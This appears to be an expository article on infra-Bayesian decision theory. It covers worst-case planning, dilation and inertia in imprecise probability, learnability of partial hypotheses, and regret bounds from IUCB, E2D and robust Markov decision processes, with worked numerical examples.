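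The worst case can also represent an environment that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Kosoy and Appel write this as a hypothesis with one environment for each possible prediction, and give the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst environment is then always the one that predicts correctly. Taking one box guarantees a million dollars and taking both guarantees a thousand, so the agent takes one.

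### Dilation and inertia

Conditioning every member of a set has other odd effects, which writers on imprecise probability studied before infra-Bayesianism. One is dilation, the subject of a 1993 paper by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and F is an unrelated event with an unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. A witness reports whether the two match, where a match means heads with F true or tails with F false. The probability of heads is 1/2 before the report, p after a report of a match, and 1 − p after a report of a mismatch. Either report therefore widens the interval for the probability of heads from a single point to [0, 1].

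Before the report, an agent with a ticket that pays 1 on heads would refuse to sell it for 0.4, since the ticket's guaranteed expected payoff is 0.5. After either report that guarantee drops to 0, so the agent sells for 0.4 and would have done better to ignore the report.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. Suppose the witness reports a match, and the agent would have kept the ticket after a mismatch. Keeping it now is worth p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 under every member. Selling it is worth 0.5 · 0.4 + (1 − p)/2, which can be as low as 0.2, so the agent keeps the ticket.

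Inertia is the opposite problem, in which an interval never gets narrower. For example, the coin's interval stayed at 0.3 to 0.7 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the set contains every possible bias, the interval stays at [0, 1]. Hill (2022) lists two situations that make it especially hard to update imprecise beliefs, complete ignorance and a surprising event.

Walley solved this by excluding from the set any priors that take too much data to move. After h heads in N tosses, one version of his model puts the probability of heads on the next toss between h/(N + 2) and (h + 2)/(N + 2). This interval starts at [0, 1] and narrows to between 0.699 and 0.701 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Whoever uses the model has to choose the constant, here 2, which determines how much data it takes to move the priors in the set.

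Infra-Bayesianism keeps some inertia by design. The agent with two levers stays with the second lever even if the first keeps paying more, because its only hypothesis allows the probabilities to change at any step. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since an adversary could make the first lever look attractive and then lower its payoff as soon as the agent switched. As with the coin, the agent can learn more only if it also has narrower hypotheses, such as one on which the first lever always pays with probability at least 0.6.

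### Learning to get what a hypothesis guarantees

An agent with many hypotheses learns if it eventually does as well as if it had known from the start which of them were true. To make this exact, let each reward be between 0 and 1, and multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so that the total also stays between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent looks further ahead, and a fixed number of exploratory steps reduces this scaled total by less and less.

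The regret of a policy with respect to a partial hypothesis H is the maximin value of H minus the value the policy guarantees under H. A class of hypotheses is learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ so that the regret with respect to every H in the class goes to zero as γ goes to 1. The policy may depend on γ but not on which H is true.

If the true environment is a member of H, the agent's expected reward is at least its guarantee under H, and so at least the maximin value of H minus the regret. Because this holds for every true partial hypothesis in the class, the agent's long-run reward is at least the highest maximin value among them, up to a vanishing error. The agent may still earn less than the best policy for the true environment would. For example, if the only true hypothesis in the class has a maximin value of 0.4, the definition requires no more than 0.4.

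*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) proves that an agent can learn any countable class of hypotheses that give each lever its own credal set of outcomes at every step. A general theorem reduces the proof to finite classes. The agent usually pulls the lever with the best average so far. It tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them.

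Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.6 from the first lever. The agent pulls that lever infinitely often, and each pull pays at least 0.6 on average, so by the law of large numbers the lever's recorded average can't stay below 0.6. If another lever's average falls below 0.6, the agent stops using that lever except to explore. An adversary can make a bad lever look good only by letting it pay well, and the agent keeps those payments, so the agent's overall average can't stay below 0.6.

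The result extends to environments with finitely many hidden states if the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does within the hypothesis's limits. The agent can also use prior weights instead of a special learning method. If a countable class is learnable and every hypothesis in it has positive weight, the policies with the highest weighted average of guarantees learn the class. Finding such policies usually takes too much computation to be practical.

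### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Some classes of environments can't be learned because exploring them is too dangerous. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses a pair of environments based on an example by Hutter. In one, going left at the first step leads to heaven, where the agent gets the highest reward forever, and going right leads to hell, where it gets the lowest. In the other, the directions are reversed. If the agent goes left with probability z, its regret against the best policy is 1 − z in the first environment and z in the second. The two add up to 1 however far ahead the agent looks, so they can't both go to zero.

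Each of these environments is also a partial hypothesis with a single member, so infra-Bayesianism doesn't make the pair learnable. Putting both environments into one hypothesis would make the class learnable, but only by lowering the benchmark. Whichever direction a deterministic policy takes, the worst case is hell, so the maximin value is 0. Every policy attains that value, so the hypothesis again gives no guidance.

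Theorems about learnability therefore assume that there are no traps, meaning that no short series of mistakes has permanent consequences. This is why the result about hidden states requires that the agent can return to any state. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, since the real world is full of them, "most notably death".

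### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

In the online discussion of Kosoy and Appel's introduction, a reader imagined an agent choosing between levers while a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any time. If the agent plans for the worst case, it assumes the meteor will hit, so its choice of lever doesn't matter. It would spend its time on whatever still has value if the meteor hits, such as tearful goodbyes.

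The reply was that this happens only if the agent puts the meteor and the normal world into the same set. Suppose instead that it assigns probability 0.95 to a hypothesis under which the levers work normally, and 0.05 to one under which anything may happen. If every action has the same guaranteed value under the second hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to each action's value and does not affect the choice. The same is true of a hypothesis under which everything will be wonderful whatever the agent does.

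The difference is large even if the choice of action still matters when there is a meteor. Suppose pulling a lever guarantees 0.4 in the normal world and 0 with a meteor, while saying goodbye guarantees 0.1 in the normal world and 0.05 with a meteor.

| Action | Both cases in one set | Separate hypotheses, weights 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 0 | 0.38 |
| Say goodbye | 0.05 | 0.0975 |

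The reply answers the objection as long as the agent can give a probability to the hypothesis that anything may happen. It doesn't help if the agent has no basis for such a probability, which is the situation credal sets are meant for. The agent's designer has to decide which uncertainties get weights and which go inside a set, and the table shows how much depends on that decision.

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic, using two levers that give a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better lever also sometimes subtracts 1,000 from the agent's reward. The infra-Bayesian agent put the safe and risky worlds into one set, while the Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for the true world.

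| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When nearly all were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. The levers differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 in a safe world equals 99 pulls of the worse lever. The experiment shows little about moderate errors in the prior, because the only wrong prior tested was off by a factor of 99.

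Another participant in the online discussion asked why the theory uses the worst case, since other rules for combining the members of a set might work equally well. The answer was that if the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, planning for the worst case ensures that the agent earns at least the amount guaranteed under that hypothesis. Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee. According to the same answer, the popular alternative of minimising the largest possible regret reduces to the maximin rule if the hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function.

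These guarantees allow an agent that has prepared for the worst to act foolishly after good luck that none of its hypotheses explain. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a sequence of good and bad bits in which the bad ones come exactly at the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. About 61% of positions are square-free. The agent loses 10 for each bad bit and 1 each time it takes a useless action. A foolish policy takes the useless action at every step for as long as the bits follow this pattern.

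If the agent's only hypothesis makes no prediction about the bits, the foolish policy has no regret, because in the worst case every bit is bad and any sensible policy would also lose 10 per step. If the bits followed the pattern that triggers the useless action, the agent would lose only 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per step, so this is never the worst case. But if the real environment does follow the pattern, the agent wastes 1 at every step forever.

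A second hypothesis can rule out the foolish policy without describing the whole pattern. Suppose it predicts that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is good. At most two thirds of the bits can then be bad, so a sensible policy loses at most 6.67 per step, while the foolish policy can lose 7.08. The foolish policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.41 against the maximin value of the second hypothesis, and an agent that learns both hypotheses can't follow it. A complete hypothesis would have to predict every bit to give the same protection. Still, nobody knows how broad a class of hypotheses must be to protect an agent in the environments it is likely to meet.

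### Does a complex world justify indeterminate beliefs?

Kosoy's case for partial hypotheses begins with the fact that a learner is simpler than its world. Some people think this implies that beliefs in general should be indeterminate, so that a person may have no exact probability that, for example, a policy will do more good than harm. Others have disputed this online.

One participant objected that the argument proves too much, because essentially every environment is more complex than we are. On this view, some indeterminacy is always present, and a model more complicated than a Bayesian one is justified only if there is enough of it. Someone who must choose between two options still has to rely on a best guess.

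The defender of indeterminate beliefs agreed that complexity alone doesn't show when a belief should be indeterminate, and thought that many infra-Bayesians would not suspend judgement in the cases the defender had in mind. But the defender rejected the appeal to better decisions. If "better" means a higher expected utility, the comparison already assumes exact probabilities. And someone who names a best guess under pressure doesn't necessarily believe it.

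The learnability theorems show that an agent can use sets of distributions to secure rewards in a world it can't fully describe, provided that some of its sets contain the truth and that it can recover from its mistakes. They don't determine how wide the probability interval should be for a given question. The interval [0, 1] is always true but guarantees nothing, and narrowing it strengthens the guarantee at the risk of making it false.

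## Regret bounds for agents with partial hypotheses

The learnability theorems guarantee that an agent's regret against every true partial hypothesis vanishes in the long run, but they give no rate. Later work gives rates for an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision.

In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action a and observes an outcome o, and the two together determine a reward between 0 and 1. A partial hypothesis M assigns to every action a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. If M is true, nature draws the outcome from some member of M(a), and it may switch to another member in every round, in response to anything that has happened so far. Let f(a) be the lower expectation of the reward under M(a), so that the maximin value of M is the largest f(a). Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret of a policy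 against M as

T · max f(a) − expected total reward,

calculated for the worst environment that M allows.

### What the agent competes with

Suppose a hypothesis puts the mean reward of action A between 0.4 and 0.9, and that of action B at exactly 0.5. A guarantees a mean reward of only 0.4 and B guarantees 0.5, so the maximin value is 0.5. If A's mean reward is in fact 0.8, an agent that always chooses B still has no regret relative to the maximin value, although it receives an average total reward of 500 over 1,000 rounds and could have received 800 by choosing A.

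Suppose the class also contains a second true hypothesis, that A yields a reward of at least 0.7, with no constraint on B. Its maximin value is 0.7, and the agent that always chooses B falls 200 short of this benchmark over the same 1,000 rounds. An agent with low regret against both hypotheses has to earn about 700. It need not earn 800 unless the class also contains a true hypothesis that guarantees nearly that much.

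With only two actions, an agent could do better without any hypotheses. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reviews algorithms for adversarial bandits, where the rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. With n actions, the regret of these algorithms over T rounds, measured against the best fixed action in hindsight, is of order √(nT). In the example, they would eventually earn close to 0.8 per round. Partial hypotheses become useful when there are too many actions to try one by one, or when each action is a plan with several steps.

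An agent that learns plans may be unable to match the best plan in hindsight. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* with an example that works like a combination lock. Each episode has H steps, with two possible states and two actions at each step, and a fixed secret string of H bits determines which action is right in each state. Right actions keep the agent on a path that is drawn at random for each episode, so the states it passes through look random whether or not its actions were right. Only the reward at the end gives information about the string, and it is high only if every action was right.

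The agent therefore has to search through 2^H combinations. Its regret against the best fixed policy is at least on the order of √(2^H · T) or T, whichever is smaller. With H = 20, the regret grows in proportion to T for roughly the first million episodes, and unlimited computing power would not reduce it. Appel and Kosoy cite this result as their reason for using the maximin value instead.

The lock depends on nature using very many different paths. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an algorithm that competes with the best policy in hindsight, as long as the number of different policies the opponent uses grows more slowly than √T. An algorithm can compete with the maximin benchmark without this limit.

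### Hypotheses given by linear equations

In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent controls a city's traffic lights. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day the agent sets how long the lights at the two crossings stay red and green, and its reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting. The hypothesis fixes the expected traffic on the third road and the expected combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. It does not specify how residents divide between the two, which may depend on the weather, the films showing, or the lights themselves.

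If both crossings have the same settings, the total wait doesn't depend on how the residents split between them. If the settings differ, in the worst case every resident uses the crossing with the longer wait. The agent can therefore treat both crossings alike, and it needs to learn only the two totals. Suppose each light must last at least a minute. If the residents' traffic is 0.6 and the third road's is 0.1, in arbitrary units, the best setting is one minute of red and one of green. If the figures are 0.8 and 0.05, the residents should get two minutes of green for each minute of red.

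An ordinary stochastic bandit algorithm doesn't fit this problem because the residents' choices follow no fixed distribution. An adversarial one doesn't fit either, because there are infinitely many possible settings and results for one may not carry over to similar ones. A small change in a light might make many drivers switch roads at once.

Kosoy's linear setting covers such hypotheses. A vector θ with D_Z coordinates specifies a hypothesis. For each action, θ determines D_W linear equations, and the credal set contains every distribution whose expected outcome satisfies them. The traffic example has two equations, and θ has three coordinates, one for each total and one for an overall scale. Nature may change the distribution every day, but the permitted distributions all satisfy the same equations, so the average outcome over many days with the same settings nearly satisfies them too.

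The algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), has four steps:

1. Start with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis in the class.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set with the highest maximin value, and choose the action that attains it.
3. Repeat this action, keeping the average ȳ of the outcomes. After τ repetitions, measure how far each remaining θ is from the nearest vector whose equations ȳ satisfies exactly. Stop once the largest of these distances is at least 2(D_Z + 1) · η/√τ, where η is a constant fixed in advance.
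4. Remove every hypothesis whose distance is more than η/√τ, and return to step 2.

Random variation in the outcomes can put the true θ at a distance of up to about η/√τ, so step 4 almost never removes it. While the true θ remains in the confidence set, the hypothesis chosen in step 2 has a maximin value at least as high as the true one's. If ȳ fits the chosen hypothesis, the agent has earned about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, so its regret is small. If ȳ doesn't fit, step 4 makes the confidence set much narrower in some direction. Kosoy proves that a cut of this size removes at least 13% of a convex set's volume, and that the set becomes thin in every direction after on the order of D_Z² cuts, up to logarithmic factors.

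After N rounds, IUCB's regret is at most of the order of

(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N,

ignoring logarithms and a term that hardly grows with N. The average regret per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, because the agent only ever uses actions that are best under some hypothesis.

R limits how much an error in the average outcome can distort what the agent infers about θ. If ȳ is within δ of satisfying the true equations, the true θ is within R · δ of a vector that fits ȳ exactly.

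S is the sine of the smallest angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. Suppose the possible expected outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and an equation restricts them to a straight line that passes 0.99 from the centre. The line barely cuts the disc, and S is about 0.14. A point in the disc can then be 0.033 from the line but 0.15 from the part of the line inside the disc. An average outcome at that point nearly satisfies the equation, but its reward can be well below any reward the hypothesis allows.

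### Fixing some conditional probabilities

R and S are small for a large family of hypotheses that Kosoy calls partial conditional bandits. If each outcome is a sequence of n symbols, S is 1 and R is at most 4n. Each hypothesis in the family fixes the probabilities of the next symbol after some beginnings of the sequence and leaves them open after all others. The fixed probabilities may depend on the action and on θ. The copy rule belongs to this family, with n = 2, if each round's outcome is a free bit followed by its copy.

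Kosoy's medical example has n = 3. Each month a doctor chooses doses of several drugs, and the patient may then have any of three symptoms. The probability of symptom 1 is a known function of the doses and one unknown number that differs between patients. The probability of symptom 3 depends on the doses and on which of the other two symptoms are present, with one unknown number for each of the four combinations. Symptom 2 may depend on the patient's whole history in a way nobody understands, so the hypothesis does not predict it.

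There are five unknown numbers, and each adds two coordinates to θ, so D_Z is 10. Kosoy's version of the bound for finite sets of outcomes is then about 1,370 · √N, leaving out constants and logarithms. Rewards in this example lie between −1 and 1, so the regret can never exceed 2N, and the bound is lower than 2N only after about 470,000 months. IUCB may do far better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a regret below 2N within a patient's lifetime.

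### When the regret grows only logarithmically

As with ordinary bandits, the regret grows much more slowly if mistakes are easy to detect. Take two hypotheses, θ and θ′, where θ′ has at least as high a maximin value, but the action that is best under θ′ is not best under θ. Kosoy's gap g is the smallest distance, over all such pairs, between the expected outcomes that θ and θ′ allow for that action. If θ is true, an agent that wrongly relies on θ′ sees outcomes that refute θ′ by a margin of at least g. The regret is then at most of the order of

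R² · D_Z⁴ · D_W^(5/3) · ln N / (S² · g).

Between 10,000 and a million rounds, ln N grows by half, whereas √N grows tenfold.

Such a gap is a strong requirement. Kosoy shows that it exists if, under every hypothesis, the best action's guarantee exceeds the *highest* expected reward of every worse action by at least g. Actions A and B don't meet this condition, since A could yield 0.9 and B guarantees only 0.5.

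The constants are also large. Kosoy applies the result to repeated games in which the agent sees its opponent's moves but has to learn the payoffs. If each player has three moves, the bound is proportional to 9^(17/3) · ln N/g, or about 255,000 · ln N/g. An adversarial bandit algorithm has regret of order √(3N). If we ignore the remaining constant factors, the logarithmic bound is lower only after about 2 × 10¹³ rounds, even when g is 1, its largest possible value.

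### How much of the bound is necessary

Kosoy also proves lower bounds that hold for every algorithm. The table compares each quantity's exponent in IUCB's general bound with the exponent that the lower-bound examples show it must have in any bound proportional to √N.

| Quantity | Power in IUCB's bound | Power required by the lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| D_Z, coordinates of θ | 2 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1/3 |
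| 1/S | 1 | about 1/2 |
| D_W, number of equations | 5/6 | none known |

The example for S also shows why the theory uses equations. Kosoy found that simple classes of inequalities often have poor regret bounds. The hypothesis that A pays at least 0.7 is an inequality, so it falls outside the linear setting.

In the example, the agent picks a direction x in D-dimensional space, nature answers with a point y in the unit ball, and the reward is the component of y along x. The hypothesis is that y has a component of at most 1/2 along some unknown direction u. If the agent picks −u, its reward is at least −1/2. If it picks a direction more than 60° from −u, nature can answer with −x, which gives the lowest possible reward, −1. That answer rules out only the candidates for −u within 60° of x, which are a tiny fraction of all directions when D is large.

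Kosoy approximates these inequalities by equations with S close to zero. When S shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the regret is at least of the order of N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.95 for D = 41, and it approaches 1 as D grows, so no fixed exponent below 1 gives an upper bound on the regret for every D.

### A coefficient for any class of partial hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and look for a quantity that determines whether an agent can learn a given class. They start from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for complete hypotheses. The agent keeps an estimate of the outcome distribution for each action. Some hypotheses are so close to this estimate that the agent's next action won't distinguish them from it, so the agent should choose an action that has low regret under all of them. The coefficient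 is the lowest regret the agent can guarantee across these hypotheses.

For partial hypotheses, closeness has to be one-sided. The agent needs to know whether a hypothesis could have produced the outcomes it expects, not whether it expects everything the hypothesis allows. For sets of distributions Ψ and Φ, Appel and Kosoy define

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of ( min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν) ),

which is zero exactly when Φ contains all of Ψ. For D(μ, ν) they use the Hellinger distance, whose square is half the sum, over all outcomes, of (√μ(o) − √ν(o))². Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the estimate is that A pays with probability 0.8. The distance from this estimate to the hypothesis that A pays with probability at least 0.7 is zero. In the other direction it is 0.32, because the hypothesis also allows A to pay every time.

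The agent chooses a probability distribution p over actions. An imaginary adversary then gives the hypotheses weights that add up to at most 1. With actions drawn from p, the weighted average of the hypotheses' squared distances from the estimate must not exceed ε². The adversary tries to maximise the weighted average of the hypotheses' maximin values minus the reward that the estimate predicts for p. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is the value the adversary achieves against the agent's best p. It is called fuzzy because a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, at half weight. An earlier version of the coefficient ignored hypotheses beyond the limit, which left Appel and Kosoy unable to prove anything about them.

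Suppose the agent estimates that A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, and the class consists of the two hypotheses about A and B above. Only the second, that A pays at least 0.7, has a maximin value higher than the predicted rewards. If the agent plays B, the shortfall is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The hypothesis predicts nothing about B, so playing B doesn't test it and it counts in full. If the agent plays A, the shortfall is 0.1, and the squared distance between 0.6 and 0.7 is about 0.0055. If the limit on this distance is half that, the hypothesis counts at half weight, and the coefficient for this estimate is 0.05. Playing A is better because it is expected to pay more and tests the hypothesis.

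### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm E2D (Estimations to Decisions), also from Foster and colleagues, applies this calculation in every round. In the version for partial hypotheses, a round has four steps:

1. An estimator produces an estimate from the history so far.
2. The agent calculates the distribution p that minimises the fuzzy coefficient for this estimate and the remaining hypotheses.
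3. It draws an action from p and observes the outcome.
4. It removes any hypothesis whose squared distances from the estimates, added up over all rounds, exceed a limit β.

Appel and Kosoy prove that the regret over T rounds against any true hypothesis in the class is at most

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε² = β/T,

where dec(ε) is the coefficient for the least favourable estimate. The estimator must keep the total squared distance to every true hypothesis below β, and the total by which it overestimates the agent's reward below α. Each of these limits may fail with probability at most δ.

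The limit on distance also limits the overestimates when hypotheses are complete, but not when they are partial. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, the reward is always 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the distance is zero in every round, but the agent receives 0.1 less than it expects each time.

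Appel and Kosoy's estimator is a prediction market with a bettor for each hypothesis, like Kosoy's 2017 forecaster. They add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the reward is lower than forecast. The market sets each forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome, which limits how much any of them can gain.

For a finite class of m hypotheses, this gives β = ln(2m/δ) and an α that grows in proportion to √T. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, β is 12.2 for any number of rounds, and after 10,000 rounds α is about 470, or 0.047 per round. Kosoy's 2017 convergence theorem gave no such rate. The forecast is also simpler to compute because it minimises a convex function, whereas the 2017 market required computing a general fixed point.

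For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy first choose finitely many hypotheses such that every other member is close to one of them, and then enlarge each credal set to include everything nearby. If some member of the class is true, so is one of the enlarged hypotheses, so the market needs bettors only for those. Enlargement is possible because the hypotheses are sets, whereas a complete hypothesis is a single distribution and would no longer be one if enlarged.

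### What the coefficient decides

The coefficient determines whether a class can be learned with regret of order T^q for some q below 1. E2D achieves such a rate if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimator's errors grow more slowly than T. No algorithm can achieve one if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. The table gives both, ignoring regret due to estimation, with their values after a million rounds in brackets.

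| dec(ε) shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) (1,000) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) (31,600) | T^(1/2) (1,000) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) (100,000) | T^(3/4) (31,600) |

For complete hypotheses, Foster and colleagues' upper and lower bounds nearly match. A designer who knows the coefficient of a partial class can therefore tell whether learning is possible at a power-law rate, but may not know the number of rounds needed to within a factor of 30.

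For the linear hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy prove that dec(ε) is at most proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The resulting regret bound has the same form as IUCB's but is proportional to D_Z instead of D_Z², which matches the best possible rate for ordinary linear bandits. With D_Z = 10, as in the medical example, the bound is ten times smaller, so it becomes informative after about a hundredth as many rounds. Their theorem assumes finite sets of actions and outcomes, but the bound doesn't depend on their sizes.

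### Robust Markov decision processes

The same framework covers tasks with several steps if each round is a whole episode. The agent's action is then a policy for the episode, and the outcome is the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of state and action has a credal set of distributions over the reward and the next state, and nature picks one of these distributions at each step. In the corridor with the wet floor, for example, a step forward succeeds with a probability that may change each time but is always at least 0.5. The process is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which the second player chooses the distributions.

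Most research on learning in robust processes instead seeks a policy that will work in the real world after the agent trains in a central model, usually a simulator. Each credal set is a ball of a given shape around the simulator's distribution, and the policy should still work if the real world differs from the simulator by no more than the ball's radius. This requires an accurate simulator and hypotheses that describe it exactly.

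Appel and Kosoy's agent has no central model and learns from the environment in which it has to perform. The credal sets may have any convex shape. In one of their examples, a robot tidies and cooks in a house with people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects fairly well, but the people's behavior may depend on what the robot did earlier. They mention one earlier paper, by Lim, Xu and Mannor, in which the agent also learns from the robust process itself, but each credal set is either a single distribution or a set that the agent already knows.

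The class of all robust processes with given numbers of states, actions and steps is too large for the market estimator, because a credal set can have infinitely many corners. Appel and Kosoy replace each process with a much simpler partial hypothesis that, like a value-equivalent model, keeps only what the plan needs. For each state and step, the hypothesis has one recommended action and one inequality, which requires the expected value of the reward plus some function of the next state to be at least a certain number. It doesn't constrain the outcomes of other actions. If the function is the maximin value of the next state and the number is the maximin value of the current state, an agent that follows the recommendations secures the original guarantee. In the corridor, the inequality at each position means that a step forward succeeds with probability at least 0.5.

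The new regret bound is of the order of H · √(S³AT), where H is now the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, was H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). For H = 10, S = 10 and A = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is 707 · T^(1/2) and the earlier one is 368 · T^(2/3). With these values, the new bound is lower after 50 episodes.

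But the two bounds use different reward scales. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total for an episode can reach 10, while Appel and Kosoy assume in effect that the guaranteed total is at most 1. On Appel and Kosoy's scale, the earlier bound is ten times smaller, 36.8 · T^(2/3).

| Episodes | Appel and Kosoy, regret per episode | Tian and colleagues, regret per episode |
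|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 7.07 | 1.71 |
| 10⁶ | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 10⁸ | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.0071 | 0.017 |

Since the regret per episode can't exceed 1 on this scale, neither bound is informative at 10,000 episodes. They cross at T = S⁷ · A, which is 50 million episodes. The new bound has the better rate in T, but it grows much faster with the number of states.

The older method is also practical to run, because each step takes little computation. Tian and colleagues' agent never sees the opponent's moves, so it can't learn the rules of the game even from unlimited data, and their algorithm doesn't estimate them. In each state, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the actions as an adversarial bandit algorithm would, using the reward plus an optimistic estimate of the next state's value.

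Appel and Kosoy say that they do not address computational efficiency. Their agent must optimise over policies for a whole episode, and with 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, deterministic policies alone. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T with a factor polynomial in H, S and A. Such an algorithm was already known for agents that observe the opponent's actions, but they consider that assumption unnatural when the opponent represents whatever a hypothesis does not specify.

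### A stronger benchmark in 2026

Two papers from 2026 study the same games with a benchmark between the maximin value and the best policy in hindsight. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduces the corresponding regret, called empirical Nash-value regret. It is stricter than regret against the maximin value, and it equals regret against the best policy in hindsight if the opponent never changes its policy. For example, if someone wets the corridor floor by the same rule in every episode, the agent has to do nearly as well as the best policy for that rule.

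The paper's algorithm adapts to how much the opponent changes. If the opponent switches policy L times in T episodes, the regret is at most on the order of √(LT), so a hundred times as many switches makes the bound ten times larger. Another bound depends on how widely the opponent's policies vary. If the opponent changes constantly, the algorithm guarantees only the older rate of T^(2/3).

In November, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed this exception in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. Their algorithm's regret by the stricter measure is at most of the order of H^(3/2) · S · √(AT) against any opponent. The algorithm keeps a collection of candidate predictions of future losses, each with its own policy. They describe the worst-case √T rate as an open question until then, although Appel and Kosoy had proved it for the maximin value a year earlier.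 The new bound grows in proportion to S instead of S^(3/2). For H = 10, S = 10 and A = 5, it comes to 707 · √T, which would be a tenth of Appel and Kosoy's bound if the reward per step can be as high as 1, as in Tian and colleagues' games.
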